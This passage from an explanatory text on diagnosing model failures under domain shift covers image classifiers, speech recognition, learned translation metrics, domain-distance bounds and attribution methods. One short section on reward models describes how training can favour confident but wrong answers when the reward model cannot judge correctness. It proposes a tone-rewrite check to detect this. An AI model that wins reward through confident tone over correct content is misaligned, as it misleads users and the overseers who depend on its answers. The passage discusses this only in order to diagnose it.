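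*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that classifiers' accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, and names changed backgrounds and unseen species as causes. A classifier can still correctly label a coyote in unfamiliar bushes, but when a species was absent from its training data, it has to choose a wrong one because the right one isn't on its list. The parliamentary phrase table had the same problem, with no "method" for "mode". The paper's pipeline first runs a general animal detector, which finds animals of any species, and then trains a classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. The new labels supply the missing species, and the detector reduces the influence of the background.

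*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) turned this double change into a public competition, with a test region whose species only partly overlap with those in training. A recent method, *WildIng* (2026), still addresses the move between regions. It uses images of single animals cropped from photographs taken in the African savanna (46 classes) and the American Southwest (16 classes). Cropping removes most of the scenery, but the American images also have problems with darkness, motion blur and animals too close to the lens, any of which can make a familiar species look unfamiliar.

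### What an unseen image is

A developer can list the words or hospital codes that never occurred in training, but no such list exists for images. Each pixel is a number within a fixed range, and every value in that range has occurred many times in training. Whole photographs almost never repeat, so nearly every test image would count as unseen, even in an ordinary test on the source domain.

The definition that Blitzer, Foster and Kakade used for text can also apply to images, because it concerns directions instead of words. The directions are then in the space of features that a network computes. An image is unseen to the extent that it differs from the source images along directions in which they hardly varied.

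Unlike a list of words, this definition depends on the network. Suppose a network has learned to tell horses from cows by the outline of the body. A zebra may produce almost the same features as a horse, so it counts as familiar even though no zebra appeared in training. The reverse also happens. In Zech and colleagues' features, the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did. An X-ray from a fourth hospital could therefore lie far from all the training images because of its scanner, even though the lungs in it look ordinary.

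### Speech

Speech recognition combines both situations, because its input is sound, which has no vocabulary, and its output is words. As in the choice between two senses of a word, a recogniser has to weigh how well each possible wording w fits the audio a against how likely that wording is in the first place:

p(w | a) ∝ p(a | w) · p(w)

An invented example shows how a rare term and an unfamiliar accent can together cause an error that neither would cause alone. A doctor says "heparin", and the sound fits that word 30 times better than it fits "happen in". The recogniser learned mostly from everyday conversation, so it treats "happen in" as 10 times more likely in such a sentence. Overall, "heparin" is still three times as likely, and the recogniser gets it right. If the doctor has an accent that was rare in training, the sound might fit "heparin" only five times better. "Happen in" is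 then twice as likely, and the recogniser gets the word wrong. The same accent would not cause this error with a common word, because the recogniser already treats common words as likely.

The two factors need different remedies. A list of the drugs that a clinic prescribes can raise p(w) for "heparin", but it doesn't help the model with the accent. Recordings of speakers with that accent improve p(a | w), but they don't raise p(w) for a drug that none of the speakers mentions.

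In the extreme case, the recording is silent. Silence fits no wording better than another, so p(w) alone decides what a recogniser writes, if it writes anything. The recogniser can learn to write nothing if the silent recordings in its training data have empty transcripts. But if those recordings come from videos whose captions thank the audience over a silent closing shot, it learns to transcribe silence as thanks. This text is fluent, like the drug warnings that the medical translation system produced from lines of the Koran.

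The usual measure of accuracy can miss these failures. The word error rate is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words actually spoken

One wrong word in a 20-word sentence gives a word error rate of 5%, whether that word is a drug name or "the". The rate is undefined for a completely silent recording, because the number of errors is divided by the number of words spoken, which is zero. A test set that contains only speech also doesn't measure what the recogniser does with silence.

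### Models that grade translations

BLEU has no learned weights, but many researchers now prefer trained metrics such as COMET, which start from a pretrained language model and are trained on human ratings to score translations. Most of these ratings come from the yearly evaluations of WMT, a machine translation conference. The evaluations often reuse the same kinds of text, so a trained metric has its own source domain.

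Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested what happens outside it. Experts with medical experience produced about 25,000 judgements of translated biomedical abstracts in 11 language directions. To measure how well a metric agreed with the experts, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

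They measured each metric's advantage over simple metrics like BLEU, which they assumed work equally well everywhere. They could not compare a metric's τ in the two domains directly, because τ also depends on how varied the translations are and how consistently people rate them. The trained metrics had a much smaller advantage on biomedical text than on WMT text, and sometimes none. Metrics that use a pretrained model without learning from ratings showed no such loss.

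Further experiments suggest that COMET's trouble with biomedical text came from what it had learned from its training ratings, not from missing knowledge of medical language. Additional training on WMT ratings did not make COMET sharply worse on biomedical text, so it had not learned to grade such text and then forgotten. Training the underlying language model on biomedical text did not help COMET, though it did help BERTScore, a metric that compares the model's internal representations directly. Biomedical ratings helped most, with a thousand raising COMET's τ from 0.287 to 0.313 and six thousand raising it to 0.328.

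The errors also differed. In the biomedical set, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT set, but the errors were more often serious. A metric that has learned mainly from frequent small mistakes may give the wrong weight to rare large ones. COMET still agreed with the experts better than any other metric on biomedical text, so the result is no reason to return to BLEU. But when a system's COMET score changes in a new domain, some of the change may come from the metric. Zouhar and colleagues tested only one new domain, so their results don't show how large this effect is in others.

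Reward models have the same weakness in principle. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and typically learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In the common design, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is the score. Training raises the weight of anything that goes with preferred answers, whether it is correctness or merely length and a confident tone. On familiar subjects, correctness may outweigh the rest. Suppose that a correct answer gains 2 points there and a confident tone gains 0.5. On a subject where the reward model cannot recognise a correct answer, the 2 points disappear and the tone decides, as "Christmas" decided the review of the cracked lid.

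Errors in a reward model can do more harm than errors in a translation metric, because the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. If confident wrong answers score higher than hesitant right ones, training makes the wrong answers more frequent. A direct check is to rewrite an answer in a different tone without changing its content. If the score depends only on content, it will stay the same.

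## Methods for finding the cause

Rewriting an answer in a different tone tests one suspicion about one model. A developer who knows only that accuracy has dropped in a new domain must first narrow down the possible causes. The methods they can use depend on whether they have unlabelled data from the new domain, labels for some of it, or access to the model itself.

### With unlabelled data only

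The simplest measure is the share of words in the target text that never occurred in training. It should include repeated occurrences, because an unseen word can cause an error each time it appears. In the biomedical tagging test, about 23% of the words were unseen, and they accounted for roughly 60% of the errors. A model that splits words into pieces has almost no unseen input in this sense, so the developer can instead count words that are rare in large text collections, as in the study of Galen.

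Perplexity covers more, since both unfamiliar words and unfamiliar constructions raise it. But low perplexity is only weak evidence that a model understands the text. Of the three kinds of word in NEO-BENCH, old words with new meanings had the lowest perplexity but also the fewest correct definitions.

The developer can also train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. Every source text gets the label 0 and every target text the label 1, so no human has to judge anything. If e is the classifier's error rate on held-out texts, half of them from each domain, the proxy distance between the domains is

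2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.40 gives 0.4, and an error of 0.05 gives 1.8. The maximum distance is 2.

The formula comes from a more general definition in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The distance is twice the largest difference between the domains in the rate of "yes" answers, across all the yes-or-no rules that a given type of model can express. Suppose the rule with the largest difference says "yes" to 95% of the target texts and 5% of the source texts. The difference is 0.9 and the distance is 1.8, the same as for a domain classifier that is wrong 5% of the time.

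The distance includes differences that have nothing to do with the task, such as a different scanner or metal token, which does not change what pneumonia looks like. The network that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from was almost never wrong, so the distance between the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays is very close to 2. Yet the pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai did only somewhat worse at the NIH.

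### What the distance guarantees

Ben-David and colleagues use a distance of this kind to limit how badly a model can do in the target domain. For a two-way classifier h with source error ε_S(h) and target error ε_T(h), and leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d + λ

Here λ is the lowest total error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that a single model of the same type can have over both domains. That model, h*, is the best joint predictor. The distance d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models of this type, between how often the two models disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other.

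The proof takes three steps:

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½·d.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

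The bound is the sum of these terms. A developer can measure the source error with source labels and approximate the distance with unlabelled data. But λ includes ε_T(h*), an error on the target, which nobody can compute without target labels.

Changed weights show up in this last term, λ. If the words "cat" and "dog" swap places, the distance is zero because the pictures stay the same, and the source error can also be zero. But any model that is right about a picture in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 1 and the bound allows a target error of 100%, which is what the old classifier gets. A developer who looked only at the two measurable terms, source error and distance, would have expected perfect accuracy.

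Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target, and treated λ as negligible. This is reasonable for reviews, because a classifier that gives positive weights to all favourable words and negative weights to all unfavourable ones should do well on any product. They point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

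More distant source domains did lead to higher target error in their experiments, but the bound's numerical value was useless. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error of a coin toss. The proxy is also smaller than the distance in the theorem, so the true error can exceed a bound computed with it. The distance can be too pessimistic as well, since the coupled method for unseen words can in theory transfer perfectly between domains that are easy to tell apart.

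### How well similarity predicts accuracy

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but typical cases may be more regular. In *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, Van Asch and Daelemans (2010) divided British books and periodicals into nine subject areas, such as commerce, arts and applied science. They trained part-of-speech taggers on each area and tested them on the other eight, which gave 72 pairs. For each pair, they measured how similar the two areas' word frequencies were and checked how closely this similarity correlated with the tagger's accuracy.

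| Tagger | Correlation with similarity | Best minus worst accuracy (points) | Average width of the 95% prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label for each word | 0.91 | 12.7 | 4.36 |
| Memory-based | 0.93 | 5.84 | 1.92 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | 4.93 | 1.59 |

For the last tagger, a straight line fitted to the other pairs predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 points in 19 cases out of 20. Without the line, a developer would know only that accuracy lay within a range of nearly five points.

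The measure that worked best was a Rényi divergence,

1/(α − 1) · log₂ Σₖ pₖ^(1−α) · qₖ^α

where pₖ and qₖ are the relative frequencies of word k in the two collections and α is 0.99. It looks like a comparison of all the word frequencies, but in this form it is mostly a count of missing words. A word that is absent from either collection adds nothing to the sum, while a word that occurs in both adds roughly qₖ, however different its two frequencies are. If 10% of the second collection consists of words missing from the first, the score is about −100 · log₂ 0.9, or 15. The scores in the study ran from about 6 to 25, which missing shares of 4% to 16% would produce. So the strong correlation is probably further evidence that unseen words cause much of a tagger's loss, and it does not show that the measure detects anything else.

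The conditions were favourable because all the texts were published British writing and the "correct" labels came from automatic taggers, whose habits another tagger can learn. Van Asch and Daelemans also found that the linear relation disappears for algorithms whose output depends only weakly on the training text. Subject areas were also uneven categories. Two samples from the leisure texts differed almost as much (6.0) as social science did from world affairs (6.3), although the samples for these comparisons were not the same size.

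In *Automatic Domain Adaptation for Parsing*, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2010) studied larger differences between domains and a harder task, parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their parser, trained on the Wall Street Journal, had an F1 of 89.0 on that newspaper, 83.8 on the Brown corpus, 78.5 on telephone conversations and 74.9 on biomedical abstracts. They then built 1,040 parsers from different mixtures of training collections, tested each on six domains and fitted a linear formula to the 6,240 results. They tried many measures in the formula and kept three: the share of words in one domain that never occur in the other, the similarity in the frequencies of the 50 most common words, and how evenly the mixture drew on its sources.

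The formula's typical error was about half a point of F1 in the rounds they used to choose these measures. They then held out one domain at a time and used the formula to pick a parser for it. The chosen parsers averaged 84.0, compared with 84.3 for the best of all the mixtures and 81.0 for using the Journal parser almost everywhere. Mixing all the collections evenly, including text that other parsers had labelled, gave 83.4, so most of the gain over the Journal parser required no prediction.

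Both studies show that a developer can estimate the size of a loss quite closely from raw text. But both needed labelled text from several other domains to fit the line, which is reliable only if the new domain reduces accuracy in the same way as those did. A domain with familiar vocabulary but changed weights would look close to the source and still have one of the largest losses.

### Estimates from the model's own answers

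Later methods use the model's answers on the target data instead of the words in it. One kind estimates accuracy with a confidence threshold. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of held-out source examples. The developer sets the threshold so that the same share of those examples, 90%, lies above it, say at 0.7. If 25% of the target examples fall below 0.7, the estimated target accuracy is 75%.

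This works if the model's confidence falls at the same rate as its accuracy, but Ovadia and colleagues found that confidence usually falls too slowly. How well the method works also depends on the cause of the failure. In the invented book-review classifier, "a breeze to clean" has a confidence of 50% and correctly falls below the threshold. "Predictable results every time" is misclassified with 82% confidence, so the method counts it as correct.

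Agreement between models is another signal. The developer trains two models on the same source data from different random starting points and counts how often their answers differ on the target. Wherever they differ, at least one of them is wrong, so

(error of A + error of B) / 2 ≥ rate of disagreement / 2

If two models disagree on 20% of the texts, their average error is at least 10%. Calculating this lower bound requires no labels. But low disagreement doesn't show that the error is low, because two models that always agree can both be wrong. For example, two models trained on the same book reviews both learn a negative weight for "predictable", so both can misclassify texts from a new domain where the word is praise.

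Estimating accuracy from disagreement requires assuming that the two are related in the same way in the target domain as in the source domain. Every estimate made without labels needs some assumption of this kind, because the texts alone don't determine which labels are correct.

### Dividing a loss with some target labels

A few hundred labelled examples are enough to measure the loss in accuracy. With 400 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the estimate is within about four percentage points of the true accuracy 19 times out of 20. These examples are too few to train most models, but they are enough to start dividing the loss into parts.

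*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* sets out the decomposition that Liu and colleagues applied to census data. Its running example is the employment model from West Virginia, which is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Changes in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and employment, or in both could have caused the nine-point drop. Ideally, one would separate these causes by varying the inputs while keeping the relation fixed, and then doing the reverse. But the source and target data each show the relation only for the inputs they contain.

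The method therefore compares relations only on inputs that are common in both domains. It defines a shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p_S(x) · p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

which is small wherever either domain rarely has the input x. Write E(a, b) for the model's average error when the inputs are distributed as in a and the relation between inputs and outputs is that of b. The increase in error from source to target is then the sum of three differences:

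- harder mix: E(shared, source) − E(source, source)
- changed relation: E(shared, target) − E(shared, source)
- new inputs: E(target, target) − E(shared, target)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the three always add up to the whole increase.

In an invented example, a classifier trained on book reviews is used on reviews of kitchen products. Some of these reviews contain lists of specifications, which none of the book reviews did.

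| Kind of review | Share of source (%) | Share of target (%) | Share of shared distribution (%) | Error in source (%) | Error in target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75 | 25 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Long | 25 | 25 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| With specifications | 0 | 50 | 0 | – | 50 |

The error is 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · 30 = 15% in the source and 0.25 · 20 + 0.25 · 40 + 0.5 · 50 = 40% in the target. On the shared distribution, the error is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 30 = 18% with the source relation and 0.6 · 20 + 0.4 · 40 = 28% with the target relation. Of the 25-point increase, 3 points come from a harder mix of familiar reviews, 10 from a changed relation and 12 from new inputs.

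The remedy depends on which part is largest. If it is the harder mix, the developer can reweight the source examples. If it is the new inputs, the developer should label examples of exactly those inputs. If it is the changed relation, the developer needs labels from across the target domain, or an extra variable that makes the relation the same in both domains. According to the paper, the division between the harder mix and the new inputs is partly arbitrary, so developers should not read much into it.

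Real inputs do not divide cleanly into three kinds, so the method again uses a domain classifier. With equally large samples from the source and target, the classifier gives each input x a probability π(x) of coming from the target. Each source example then gets the weight π(x), and each target example gets the weight 1 − π(x). The weighted samples both resemble the shared distribution. These weights lie between 0 and 1, unlike the ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) used to correct for covariate shift, which has no upper limit.

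When the domains barely overlap, the changed relation is hard to measure. Suppose that short and long reviews together make up only 1% of the kitchen reviews instead of half. Then only about ten of 1,000 labelled target reviews are of a kind that also occurs in the source. An error rate of 30% measured on ten examples is uncertain by almost 30 percentage points either way. Nearly all the rest of the loss counts as an effect of new inputs, even if it arises because familiar words need different weights in reviews with specifications.

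Text domains usually hardly overlap when x is the complete wording, because a good classifier can tell almost any book review from a kitchen review. The paper allows a coarser description in place of x, such as the model's own internal features. This increases the overlap, but it also attributes some of the loss to a changed relation instead of changed inputs, for the same reason that "predictable results every time" could count as either kind of shift.

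The choice of x also matters for surface features. Suppose a model relies on the background to classify birds, and loses accuracy because mismatched backgrounds are more common in the target domain. If x is the whole photograph, the relation between x and the label has not changed, since a waterbird on land is a waterbird in both domains. The decomposition therefore attributes the loss to a harder mix of images. If x is the background alone, the relation has changed. A developer who saw only the result for whole photographs could easily conclude that the target images were difficult, and never suspect the background.

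Diagnosis matters less when more labelled target examples are available. Ben-David and colleagues considered a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a distance between domains typical of their product reviews. They estimated that once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, source examples do more harm than good, however many there are.

### Changing one feature at a time

Decomposition works on whole collections and cannot identify the feature responsible for an error. To find that feature, the developer has to change inputs using minimal edits, each of which alters one feature and keeps everything else the same. If replacing a person's name in a review changes a classifier's prediction, the name influenced the prediction. This test requires no assumptions about distributions, only access to the model's inputs and outputs.

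The hard part is choosing which of the many possible edits to try and making sure that they leave the right answer unchanged. Chen and Besenk automated both. To choose, they used attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One of their methods, occlusion, removes a word t and records the change in the model's score for its answer f:

a(t) = f(x) − f(x without t)

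A language model then rewrites the most influential words, for instance by weakening "superb" to "good", or inserts a misleading word. A language-inference model must judge that the original and edited sentences imply each other. The edit must also not raise the perplexity much, because a classifier may fail on a garbled sentence only because it is garbled. Across three classification tasks and four small models, this procedure found 2.3 times as many verified failures as edits chosen by simple rules.

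Human annotators mostly agreed with the checks, but the checks can still be wrong. One example in the paper adds "albeit terrible" before the noun in "It provides a fresh perspective". Many readers would then call the review negative, so a classifier that changes its answer is not making an error. The inference model can also rely on shortcuts. BERT learned to treat overlapping words as a sign of implication, and a minimal edit leaves nearly all the words the same, so BERT may wrongly judge that one version implies the other.

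If editing a feature of an input changes the model's answer, this shows that the feature influences the model on that input. To test whether the feature also explains the drop in accuracy in the new domain, the developer can make the same edit to many of the inputs the model got wrong and count how many it then gets right.

### Comparing weights and attributions

With a linear model, the developer can inspect the weights. Comparing a classifier trained on labelled source data with one trained on labelled target data shows which features have different weights, and Daumé's separate copies of each feature show these differences directly.

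The two classifiers can give different weights to a feature whose meaning has not changed. The weights of words that nearly always occur together, like "Hong" and "Kong", may differ for no important reason. A real difference may also come from a variable that nobody recorded.

Neural networks have too many weights to compare one by one, so researchers often compare attributions instead. A developer might average each word's attribution over the source texts and again over the target texts, then look for words whose averages differ. This method cannot detect the most important kind of error, in which a word's correct weight changes between domains but the model's weight stays the same. In the invented classifier, "predictable" contributes −1.5 in both book and kitchen reviews, even though the correct weight is different for kitchen reviews. Detecting this error requires labels, because attributions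 show only how the model uses a word, not whether that use is correct.

Attributions also mislead when two features can replace each other. For example, a network's score for praise might be the larger of two signals, one from "excellent" and one from "superb". If a review contains both words and their signals are equal, removing either word leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives each an attribution of zero, even though the two together determine the score.

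Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences that introduce two people, repeat one name and stop where the other belongs, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Fifteen internal features each responded strongly to one particular name as the answer. Disabling them weakened the model's preference for the right name, but even with all fifteen disabled at once, the model still chose it in 98% of the sentences. The more selectively a feature responded, the less effect it tended to have on the answer (correlation −0.56).

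Munigety then changed the sentences, using unfamiliar content words, new names and different phrasing. The features often responded as before but had much less effect on the answer. A developer therefore cannot assume that the model still uses a feature in a new domain just because the feature is active there. The study is by one independent researcher and covers a single small model from 2019. It gives developers a reason to test features by disabling them, but it does not estimate how often active features are misleading.

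### Counting concepts inside a language model

Munigety found those features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the internal vectors of the first in terms of a long list of possible features. If x is the internal vector for one token, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the numbers in z at zero. Researchers call the entries of z concepts, and many do respond to something recognisable, such as a place name or a legal term.

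*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of active concepts as a sign that an input is unusual for the model. The researchers trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, giving it one character at a time so that typos could not change how a tokenizer split the words. Then they added typos to new stories. The number of active concepts rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

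They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice examination covering many subjects.

| Model | Correct, clean questions (%) | Correct, typos in 5% of words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3 | 86.5 |

In Llama, the only one of the three models whose internals could be examined, the number of active concepts rose as accuracy fell. GPT-4o mini lost seven points when 5% of the words had typos, but only another six when the share rose to 75%. Typos alone would probably have caused a smaller initial drop, so some other difference between the clean and altered questions may have contributed.

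Suresh and colleagues call the extra concepts spurious and suggest that they distract the model. The evidence that they distract it is weaker than the evidence that they appear. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may need more concepts to describe a misspelled word whether or not the language model is confused. In a more direct test, Llama was trained to produce concepts for faulty speech transcripts that were closer to those for the clean text. Exact answers to questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But exact answers about the clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain apparently did not come from repairing the unusual inputs.

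The count is similar to perplexity as a tool for finding a cause. It can flag an input as unfamiliar before the model answers, and it may suggest which inputs to label first. On a small model, further training on the misspelled stories that were most unusual by the autoencoder's measure helped more than training on the least unusual ones. There is no reason to expect the count to flag "predictable results every time", because it is an ordinary phrase made of ordinary words.

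### A sequence of tests

Before looking for a cause, the developer should score the model by the same rules in both domains, because changing only the definition of sepsis moved an AUC by up to 0.09. The developer can then apply the tests below to a sample of target examples that the model got wrong.

1. Replace each rare or unseen word with a common word of the same meaning. If the answer becomes correct, the cause is an unseen word. The replacement should go into the model's input only, and a person should check that the meaning has stayed the same.

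2. If all the words are familiar, find out whether the model can produce the right output for the critical word at all. For a phrase-based translation system, this means looking in the phrase table, as WADE did. For a language model, the developer can write a sentence in which only the needed meaning makes sense. If the right output does not appear even there, but does appear once the prompt includes a definition, the cause is a new sense. This test does not apply to a two-way classifier.

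3. If the right output is available, change things that should not matter, such as names, formatting or the background of a photograph. If many wrong answers become correct, the cause is a surface feature. The same edits on examples that the model got right are a useful control, because a surface feature should also have produced some correct answers by luck, and those should now become wrong.

4. For the remaining errors, keep the model's features and fit new weights on labelled target examples, as in last-layer retraining. If accuracy recovers on other target examples, the cause is wrong weights. If it does not, the features themselves lack something, and the next step is to add a variable that might be missing, as Liu and colleagues did with language in Puerto Rico.

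The edits have to come before refitting because refitting corrects both wrong weights and reliance on a surface feature, and the recovery would look the same in either case.

In the last test, it is worth first changing only the constant for each output. If that is enough, the outputs have become more or less frequent and the other weights can stay. Ciaramita and Chapelle (2010) considered this explanation in *Adaptive Parameters for Entity Recognition with Perceptron HMMs*, after a tagger trained on news labelled a protein, "Cdc2-cyclin", as an organisation. Capitals and digits probably misled the tagger, but organisations are also very common in news. They adjusted each label's score using a rough estimate of how much more or less common that label was in the target. In tests between two news collections, where organisations made up 27% and 46% of the names, this and the other adaptation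 methods they tried brought only marginal gains. Either the estimates were too rough or the frequencies were a small part of the problem.

Some errors disappear under more than one test. In "Christmas present, lid cracked", the sequence of tests stops at the unseen word "cracked", but a developer who started by deleting "Christmas" would have blamed the surface feature. The totals for each cause therefore depend on the order of the tests. To compare causes fairly, the developer has to run every test on every error and record which changes help, alone and in combination.
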